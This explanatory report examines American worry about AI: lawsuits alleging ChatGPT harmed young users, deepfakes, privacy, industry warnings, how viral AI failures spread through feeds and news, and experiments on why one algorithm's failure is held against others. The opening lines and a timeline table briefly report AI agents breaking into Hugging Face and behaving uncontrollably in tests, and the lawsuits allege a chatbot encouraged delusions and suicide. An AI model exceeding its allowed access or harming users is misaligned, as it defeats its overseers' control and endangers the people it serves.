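These incidents closely match the fear that developers cannot reliably control their systems, because the developers themselves reported most of them. They only partly match the fear that AI will hurt ordinary people, since they occurred in tests and, in the British case, did no known damage. They are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

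### Chatbots and young users

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press, which reported the suits that month, also counts more than a dozen private cases. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policy.

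No court has ruled on the states' allegations. Even if judges accept every one, the suits will establish that particular people were harmed, but not how many of the chatbot's hundreds of millions of users were. Parents have reason to worry without knowing that number, because a few well-documented cases justify caution about a harm that is rare but irreversible. The worry therefore closely matches the kind of harm described in these cases, but how common that harm is remains uncertain.

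### Deepfakes, private data and the companies

Deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) have already harmed people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after fraudsters impersonated company staff on a video call. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, became common enough for the European Union to ban them, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Of the public's worries about AI, deepfakes probably match real events most closely, although nobody has a good count of the victims.

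Worries about privacy rest partly on events that had nothing to do with AI. About half of Americans told Pew in June that AI would make patients' health information less secure, as Yam and colleagues report. The largest known theft of American medical records, from the payment company Change Healthcare in 2024, affected about 190 million people, and the hackers got in with stolen login details. People who remember that theft have good reason to doubt that hospitals will protect the data they give to an AI system. AI companies have also made mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results showed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, many probably without realising that strangers could find them, and OpenAI withdrew the feature.

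Distrust of companies is harder to check against real events because it is a judgement of people's motives. Gallup found that 27% of respondents trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In the same year, The Star reports, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to help candidates friendly to AI. Many Americans also doubt that the government will act as a check. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Accurate reports that the industry is spending money to get light regulation can be enough to give someone a low opinion of it.

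### Warnings from the people who build AI

Many of the most frightening statements about AI come from people who run AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In 2026 he forecast an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. In September he called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

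Some people worry about AI because its developers have warned about it, rather than because of a particular event or a false impression from social media. Most people cannot evaluate forecasts about advanced AI themselves, so they reasonably give weight to those who build it. People also tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest, and a company gains little from telling customers that its product may put them out of work. Listeners may still suspect that executives exaggerate the power of their products to impress investors.

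Others in the industry complain that such talk has done damage. Tech Brew's *AI has a PR problem* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the public perception of AI "extremely hurtful, frankly". On a podcast in January 2026, Huang blamed respected figures for spreading stories about the end of the world. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella said at Davos that AI risks losing its "social permission" unless people feel it improving their lives. Quieter executives would help if Huang is right, but if Nadella is right they would change little until the benefits arrived.

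The evidence on Huang's complaint is mixed. Pew's 14-point jump in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that included the extinction statement but also the first months of ChatGPT. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting more harm than good then fell for two years, even though the warnings continued. The public has not adopted experts' optimism either. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web, 56% of AI experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. People may remember alarming forecasts better than reassuring ones, but if executives stopped making them, the public would still hear plenty from other people. The harm to the industry's image is also not evidence of whether the warnings are true.

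### Did the worry follow the events?

The order of events weakens the claim that the incidents of 2026 turned people against AI. The table lists the main incidents beside survey results from the same year.

| 2026 | What happened | What pollsters found |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Fox News: 59% of voters say AI is moving too quickly |
| March | | Quinnipiac: 70% expect fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 |
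| April | Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs in one day | |
| May | | Gallup: 79% expect job losses, up from 73% in 2025 |
| June | Florida sues OpenAI | Pew: 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited, up from 47% in 2025 |
| July | AI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| September | AI executives back a slowdown | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too quickly |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Pew: more people worry that AI is moving too fast |

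The best-known incidents of 2026 may well have hardened opinions, but they cannot have started the rise in pessimism. Quinnipiac's 14-point rise in pessimism about jobs came before the April layoffs, and a majority already thought AI was moving too quickly six months before the Hugging Face break-in. The eight states filed their suits on the third day of Pew's October interviews. Earlier events may have started the rise, since technology companies were already cutting jobs in 2025 and families had begun suing chatbot companies in 2024. Warnings, personal experience and social media were also influencing opinion before 2026, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed.

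### Reasons that people find afterwards

People who say they dislike AI because of job losses may have disliked it first and found the reason later. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at identifying the causes of their own judgements. In a study Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and almost all denied it could have mattered.

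Opinions can work the same way. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people in Sweden answer a questionnaire about moral issues, then secretly reversed the wording of some statements. Many did not notice, and about half argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer. Their arguments were sincere but could not have caused that answer.

American opinion of AI shows signs of the same process. Republicans and Democrats lived through the same layoffs and lawsuits, so events alone cannot explain why Democrats have become more concerned than Republicans. If the change of administration is part of the reason, some Democrats may now be citing jobs or the environment to explain a suspicion that is political. A worry adopted for political reasons may still fit the facts, so a close match with events does not prove that the events caused the worry.

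Questions that name a subject can also pick up a general dislike of AI, since someone who has never thought about AI and the environment can still give a negative answer. When Pew's February survey asked people about AI in their own words, 1% mentioned scams, fraud and impersonation, 1% mentioned technology companies, and less than 0.5% each mentioned education and AI agents. People name only what comes to mind first, so these figures understate how many care about each subject. Still, very few people raised these subjects unprompted, though many express concern about them when asked.

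Researchers could test whether the reason people give for disliking AI is real or a later justification. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the people who cite job losses that AI had eliminated far fewer jobs than they thought, and then ask both halves for their overall opinion of AI. If those who heard the correction believed it but disliked AI as much as the others, job losses were probably not the main reason for their dislike.

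## How does a single AI failure reach millions of people?

Most AI failures happen in private. A chatbot gives one person a wrong answer, and nobody else hears of it unless that person shares it. A failure usually becomes widely known in six steps: a user captures it, the user posts it, a feed ranks the post, other people copy it, journalists report it, and links to their stories return to the feed.

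Some failures are more likely than others to get through each step, so the failures the public hears about differ from those that usually occur. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on political posts and ordinary news headlines, so applying their results to AI failures takes some guesswork.

### Capturing and posting a failure

Users can capture only the errors they notice. Almost anyone can see that glue doesn't belong on pizza, but few people would notice if the normal range given for a blood test were slightly wrong. The errors they capture are therefore probably more absurd than the average error, and often less dangerous. Some users also provoke errors with trick questions, and others fake them by editing a screenshot, which takes about a minute.

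Posting narrows the selection further because few people post much. Pew found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Sharing of fake news is even more concentrated. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg matched more than 660,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records and reported in 2024 that 0.3% of those people had shared 80% of the group's links to fake news sites during the 2020 election.

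On forums about AI, a small group may decide which failures everyone else sees. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about AI dangers and chatbot addiction, which had more than 26,500 members in total. If those were all the posts from 2023 to 2025, fewer than one member in ten can have written one. The members who post may also enjoy stories about AI failures more than most people do.

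### How posting distorts the error rate

If users post a chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones, the chatbot can look much less accurate on social media than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 1% of them, or 10,000, are wrong. If users post one in every 100 wrong answers but only one in every 10,000 right ones, they will post 100 wrong answers and 99 right ones. About half of the posted answers will be wrong, although the chatbot is right 99% of the time.

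If e is the share of answers that are wrong, and r is how many times likelier users are to post a wrong answer than a right one, then the share of posted answers that are wrong is

e × r / (e × r + 1 − e)

The table applies this formula to other invented values. In the last row, the feed also shows each error to three times as many people as a correct answer, which changes what people see in the same way that tripling r would.

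| Invented case | Wrong answers (e) | Preference for errors (r) | Errors among the answers people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors | 0.5% | 100 | 33% |
| The chatbot makes a tenth as many errors | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| Users are less keen to post errors | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| The feed favours errors threefold | 1% | 300 | 75% |

People who see only the posts can't work out a chatbot's error rate, because they don't know how much more likely users are to post a wrong answer than a right one. When half the posted answers are wrong, the error rate could be about 1% (if users are 100 times as likely to post a wrong answer) or 9% (if they are 10 times as likely). A chatbot can also improve while its visible errors multiply. If the error rate halves but use grows tenfold, five times as many errors appear online, assuming users post the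 same share of them.

People also post impressive answers, which reduces the share of posts that show errors. If another 1% of the answers were remarkably good and users were as likely to post them as the errors, errors would make up about a third of the posts instead of half.

### Ranking the post

Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which puts the posts a user is likely to click, watch, share or comment on near the top of the feed. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it works. For each visit, the software gathers about 1,500 recent posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user doesn't follow. This is how a post by someone with 50 followers can reach strangers. A neural network then estimates the probability p that the user will like, repost or reply to each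 post, among other actions. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Posts with the highest scores appear first. In the 2023 code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5.

Suppose the network predicts that a screenshot of a silly AI answer has a 10% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.135 = 0.215. A careful post about why the error happened has the same chance of a reply, but only a 3% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a repost, so it scores 0.155. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. If the other weights stayed the same, the scores would be 0.13 and 0.07, and the screenshot's lead would grow from 39% to 86%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how likes and reposts can raise the score of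 a post that prompts little discussion.

Li and Gao argue that this substitution helps misinformation spread. In their data on the 2024 American election, they compared tweets with equal total engagement and found that replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility sources and 46% with high-credibility ones. They also rebuilt Twitter's 2023 algorithm and simulated how tweets would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to the rest, and sometimes increased it. Their relative exposure fell when the score held back any tweet that was unlikely to draw replies and quotes.

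That result comes from a simulation, and the theory treats every reply as thoughtful, though many replies on X are not. It also concerns unreliable sources, whereas many screenshots of AI failures are genuine.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence, from real feeds, that ranking favours emotional posts. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers compared them with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in random order.

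The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Sadness, anxiety and hostility toward the other political side were each higher by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they preferred the chronological set for political tweets.

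The participants, whom Milli and colleagues recruited on a crowd-working site, were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study didn't look at posts about AI, many of which are more funny than angry. But the tweets the algorithm chose also left readers slightly happier than the chronological tweets did, so a joke about a chatbot may rank well for a reason other than anger.

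### Copying

People who see a post can repost it, quote it, or save the screenshot and publish it in a post of their own. In a 2017 study of about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, Brady, Wills and colleagues found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with a 20% increase in retweets. Such words, for example "greed", express both a feeling and a judgement of right and wrong.

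Later attempts to repeat this result had mixed success. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found the effect in some collections of tweets but not others. In several collections, the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet also predicted retweets, an absurd result that suggests such correlations arise easily in large datasets. These studies observe tweets without assigning the words at random, so the effect may arise because people who write angry tweets have more followers who like anger. The 20% figure is probably too high, and it hasn't been tested on posts about AI.

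A small increase in sharing can greatly enlarge a post's audience, because the new viewers share it too. Let R be the average number of new viewers that each viewer brings in by sharing. When R is below 1, a post eventually reaches about 1 / (1 − R) times its first audience, so an R of 0.9 gives ten times the audience. If more provocative wording makes people 10% more likely to share, R becomes 0.99 and the post reaches a hundred times its first audience. Most posts have an R far below 0.9, and the same 10% barely changes their reach.

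Few posts become popular through long chains of friends. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied about a billion items shared on Twitter and found that the popular ones mostly reached people through a single large broadcast, such as a post by an account with a huge following. For an AI failure, that broadcast is often a celebrity's post or a news story.

### The press, and back to the feed

*Manufacturing Pessimism* reviews research that found newsrooms preferred negative and unexpected events long before social media. An AI failure that is already popular online suits them well because it is surprising, comes with a picture, and has a proven audience.

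Readers' clicks also favour negative stories. The news site Upworthy used to test headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, in which visitors saw 53,699 headlines more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

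The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word adds roughly three clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline. One headline gains little from this, but Upworthy's editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story, tested the most promising and learned from the results. A newsroom that keeps choosing the winners of such tests will drift toward negative wording. Visitors saw the headlines at random, but editors chose the words, so the negative headlines may also have been more vivid in other ways.

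Journalists also report online reactions as news. A video that spread in May 2026 showed graduates booing Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, when she called AI the next Industrial Revolution in a commencement speech. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) opened with the boos and went on to national polls and cancelled data centres. No AI had failed, but the video became part of a national story about public opinion in the same way a screenshot of a failure can.

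Readers then choose which news stories to share back to social media. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a 2024 study of articles from four British and American news sites, found that users were nearly twice as likely to share a negative article. The feed then affects whose posts about the story people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm increased engagement, and Nature Asia reports that it also showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets and more from activists. Many people may therefore learn of a newspaper's report from a stranger's post about the headline, without the paragraphs that qualify it.

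### Two theories of amplification

Two older theories explain why this sequence can produce a public reaction out of proportion to the original event. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed the first, the social amplification of risk, in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm while some serious ones get little attention. In their account, information about an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials and friends. Each station drops some details, stresses others and interprets what is left. The public's reaction then leads to lost sales, lawsuits or distrust of a whole industry, which can do far more harm than the event itself. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and much wider opposition to nuclear power.

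Stations can also weaken a signal. Radon gas in homes, for example, causes thousands of lung-cancer deaths a year in the United States but rarely makes the news.

Attention to AI cases is just as uneven. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024), in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, collected about 185,000 Facebook and Reddit posts on seven prominent AI stories. Over 91,000 concerned Apple's voice assistant Siri, after a whistleblower revealed that contractors listened to users' recordings. Only 525 concerned the algorithm that set British students' exam grades in 2020, because of which some students lost their university places. The Siri search probably also picked up many everyday posts about the product, so the gap overstates the difference in alarm. Still, the exam algorithm, which did the clearest harm to the most people, was one of the two least discussed stories.

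The posts were slightly positive on average, at 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average includes posts about two AI victories, in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go, and the software scored words without detecting sarcasm. Oomen and colleagues read the news coverage closely and found that the objections mostly concerned secrecy and lack of consent, and less often the technology itself.

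An availability cascade, as Kuran and Sunstein described it in 1999, begins when people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone finds a claim plausible because it is familiar and repeats it, which makes it more familiar to others. The cascade continues because people without their own information reasonably take other people's belief as evidence, and because some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid looking foolish or uncaring. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists or companies who publicise a vivid case because it serves their cause.

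A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. But the number of people who repeat a claim stops being evidence for it, since a hundred people who heard it from the same source know no more than the source did. Both theories are also better at describing a case afterwards than at predicting which event will spread. They fit the two best-known AI examples, but they would fit many others.

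### Google's AI Overviews

In mid-May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above the search results, to everyone in the United States. Quartz reports that users began posting screenshots of strange answers about a week later. The answers included advice to add glue to pizza and to eat a rock a day. Journalists reported on the screenshots within days.

Google's 30 May blog post, *AI Overviews*, explains how the real errors arose. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious web pages discuss it. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the AI treated it as a source. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. In both cases, the system repeated a joke without recognising it as one.

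Other screenshots were fakes. Google denied that its AI had ever given the widely shared answers about depression, smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in hot cars. The fake depression answer, which suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, spread through the same steps as a genuine failure. Quartz included it in a list of viral cases, and *The New York Times* had to correct an article that presented it as real.

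Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts when giving advice. It also limited the kinds of health questions the system would answer. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the marketing company BrightEdge estimated the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed those figures, saying in part that BrightEdge had looked at an unrepresentative set of searches. Fortune also reported that the glue answer could still appear. When The Verge asked how much glue to put on a pizza, the AI's answer relied on a journalist's story about the original mistake.

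Critics of AI Overviews were right that Google had released a product that could not distinguish jokes from advice, and their ridicule led Google to change it within two weeks. But the screenshots they shared were a poor guide to how often it failed, as Google argued. Google said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content. At that rate, a billion different queries could still produce up to about 140 such answers, enough for a week of headlines. Google's figure covers breaches of its content rules, not factual errors. On those, Google said only that accuracy was on a par with its older featured snippets, without giving a number.

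AI Overviews grew after the episode, and Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people used it each month. Later errors have been harder to spot. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported misleading health summaries, including normal ranges for liver blood tests that left out factors such as age and sex, and Google removed some of them. Those answers could have hurt far more people than the glue recipe, but reporters and medical experts were needed to find them.

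### The claim that 95% of company AI projects fail

The most widely repeated statistic about AI failing in business came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group with roots in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of over 300 public AI projects. In the report, 60% of companies had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully, meaning that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

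In *MIT report*, published in Fortune on 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. She described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report she was covering. The next day Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and Palantir's nearly 10%. Fortune (2025) linked the fall to the report but also to a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that investors might be in a bubble, so the report's effect on the market is uncertain.

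Few of the people who repeated the figure could have checked it. Sanders writes in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines* that he could not find the report when the story appeared and got no reply to his request for a copy. Forbes, *Harvard Business Review* and dozens of others repeated the claim, according to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In a process close to the one Kuran and Sunstein describe, each new mention made the number more familiar without adding evidence, and MIT's name gave people a good reason not to question it.

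The claim also changed as it travelled, although part of the confusion began in the report.

| Where | What the 95% or 5% describes |
|---|---|
| Chart by Challapally and colleagues | 5% of organisations had successfully implemented a task-specific AI tool |
| Their summary | 95% of organisations get zero return, and 5% of AI pilots earn millions |
| Estrada's headline | 95% of companies' AI pilots are failing |
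| Fortune, two days later | 95% of companies that invest in generative AI see no returns |

Most of the organisations behind the 95% had never run a pilot, so they had none that could fail. Wiblin points out that if 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, a quarter of those that tried succeeded. This is a better reading of the chart, but it still doesn't give a failure rate for pilots, because a company may have run ten and succeeded with one, and the report doesn't count individual pilots. Challapally and colleagues also warn that sample sizes vary between categories, so dividing 5 by 20 may mix different groups.

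The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations that gave interviews, that is about three organisations. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

Critics also questioned the motives behind the report. It mainly recommended AI agents that remember and learn, and it named NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Within days, Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) called the report propaganda, which goes too far, since the report openly states many of its limitations. But few news stories mentioned that its conclusion suited NANDA.

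The report was right that many companies were struggling to profit from AI in 2025. In an October survey by S&P Global (2025), 46% of companies said that generative AI had not had a strong positive impact on any of their business objectives, while 19% reported one on most of them. That is disappointing for an expensive technology, but far from 95% failure. Challapally and colleagues also found that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, and the researchers blamed the stalled projects mainly on tools that didn't learn or fit into people's work. Kahn (2025) made a similar point in Fortune, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, three days after the first story, when the shares had already fallen.

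Wiblin recorded his detailed correction in February 2026, six months after the headline. The episode's written summary wrongly said that over 90% of staff used AI tools regularly, when the report had said that workers at over 90% of companies did. In May 2026, Fortune's original article still gave the larger sample sizes.

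## Why is one AI failure held against AI in general?

In experiments, people who learn of one system's mistake draw conclusions about other systems, and they generalize more readily from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. For example, someone who reads that a fraud-detection system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people may also think worse of the software that sets disability benefits in Kentucky, or even of a chatbot, though the article gives no information about either.

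### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people. Its title refers to people's tendency to generalise a failure from one AI system to another more than from one person to another.

In the simplest experiment, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had decided on the cut, and the other half read an otherwise identical story in which a person had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, and the others rated a person doing the same job for Kentucky.

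The table gives the average ratings from six of the experiments, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make mistakes) to 7 (likely).

| Work that went wrong | Participants (all American) | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments | 300 people matched to the population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Detecting benefit fraud | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
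| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Benefits for poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 |

The difference is consistent but modest, between half a point and one point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about 60% of the time in the first three experiments and about 67% in the last two. With no effect, it would be 50%. People also generalised from human failures, since every rating of another person is above the midpoint of 4.

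None of these experiments had a group that read about no failure, so they do not show how much the story raised expectations of failure. Some participants may already have thought algorithms were worse at this work. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in some experiments, including the one on unemployment benefits, by telling participants that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong on average, and the gap remained.

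### Why AI systems look alike

People tend to see more variety in groups they belong to than in groups they don't. Longoni and colleagues argue that AI systems are an extreme example of a group people don't belong to. When they asked 300 people to rate how much various agents belonged to the same group as them, algorithms scored 1.86 out of 7 and human officials scored 5.34.

The experiment on unemployment benefits tested whether this matters. Participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work across the country were to one another, and they rated algorithms as more alike than people, at 5.60 against 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected mistakes. But participants rated similarity after predicting whether another system would fail, so those who had said a second algorithm would probably fail too may have rated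 algorithms as alike to be consistent.

Ignorance of AI seems to be a poor explanation. The same participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those with high scores generalised as much as those with low ones. Technology workers also generalised. However, the test covered general knowledge, and someone can know how algorithms work without knowing which company built Kentucky's.

People also expect a single AI to be more uniform in ability than a single person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimate how another person or an AI would do on the same sets. Participants expected the AI's scores to vary less from subject to subject than another person's. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to that of real people in each subject,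 and many participants saw the other player's real scores after every round.

### What stops the transfer

If people generalise because they think algorithms are all alike, telling them otherwise should make them generalise less. Longoni and colleagues tested this with 403 people, half of whom read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Among participants who had read about an algorithm's failure, the rating of a second algorithm was 5.28 without this message and 4.64 with it. Those who had read about a person's failure gave a second person 4.45 after the same message, and the difference between 4.64 and 4.45 could easily be chance.

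This is better evidence than the similarity ratings, because participants were randomly assigned to read the extra text or not. But the text stated that the algorithms would be hard to put in one group, so participants may simply have given the answer it suggested. A news story about a failure would rarely include such a paragraph.

Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who made the final decision, their rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone and 4.60 for a person. But adding oversight changed the second system itself, as well as how people saw it. If people believe a human will catch some of an algorithm's mistakes, it is sensible for them to expect fewer.

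The effect also depends on people's existing attitudes. In a further experiment with 400 people, it grew with discomfort about new technology, such as the belief that it always fails at the worst moment. Among participants who scored below 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, the experiment found no reliable difference between algorithms and people. The average score was 3.41, so the effect applied to much of the sample but not all. People who already distrust technology therefore probably draw broader conclusions about AI from each failure story than people who don't.

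### Applying for public services

Citizens usually can't choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their claim, but they can decide not to claim at all. Longoni and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to run it. Participants said they would be less likely to apply after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the averages for disability benefits were 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. They were 3.97 and 2.93 for family benefits, and 4.36 and 3.56 for help with consumer complaints.

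Transference explains only part of this reluctance. The expectation that the second system would fail accounted for a quarter to a third of the difference in each of the three experiments. The rest may come from a dislike of letting an algorithm make such decisions, which would exist even if no system had failed. Participants were also only saying what they would do in an imagined situation, and a family that needs the money may well apply regardless of what it thinks of the software.

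Another experiment measured 200 people's trust in an institution. Participants who read that an algorithm had failed in a county police department's work on preventing child abuse rated their trust in a different police department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. Those who read about a person's failure rated their trust in a different department that employed a person at 4.02. The gap between the two groups was therefore larger for trust in the institution (1.5 points) than for the expected number of mistakes (about 1 point).

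### Losing confidence in the algorithm that failed

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a drive to work. A driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a bad detour, even though they would dismiss the same mistake if they had made it themselves.

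Dietvorst and colleagues ran five similar experiments. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the true result.

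The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole reason, because in one experiment people chose between the model and a stranger.

Disappointed expectations may be part of the reason. In the trivia experiment, participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. If someone expects near-perfect answers, the first wrong one is a strong reason to lower their expectations. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up to the forecasting experiments, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

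Aversion and transference differ in what people are judging. Dietvorst's participants judged the algorithm they had seen make mistakes, whereas Longoni's judged one that had not failed. Transference also has a different remedy. Reading that algorithms have little in common closed most of the gap, which it should not have done if participants had disliked algorithms in general. One news story can have both effects, making readers give up on the product that failed and doubt its competitors.

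### Easy mistakes

A chatbot that gets a hard tax question wrong attracts little attention, but one that can't count the letters in "strawberry" looks stupid. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that this happens because people judge AI by how hard a task is for humans, a tendency it calls human projection.

With human students, it is sound to infer general ability from one failure, especially on an easy question. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 10% right. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak sees the student fail one question. If the question was easy, the chance that the student is weak rises from 50% to 95%, because weak students are 20 times as likely as strong ones to fail it (20% against 1%). If it was hard, the chance rises only to 60%, because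 weak students fail 90% of hard questions and strong students fail 60%.

A mistake on an easy problem is a worse sign than a mistake on a hard one only if the same problems are difficult for the AI and for people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to the version of ChatGPT current in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average human, but it failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so its mistakes on easy problems were no worse a sign than its mistakes on hard ones. That model is now several generations old, and its successors make far fewer mistakes in school maths. But the experiments tested people's reasoning, and people still come across AI systems that do difficult things well and simple things badly.

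Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection with a formula. The difficulty that people think a task has for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ is 0 for someone who knows exactly what the AI finds hard and 1 for someone who judges it entirely as a human. To look for signs of projection, they paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others for predictions about a random person. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the problems that humans found easiest and 65% of those that humans found hardest, although its real success rate hardly varied.

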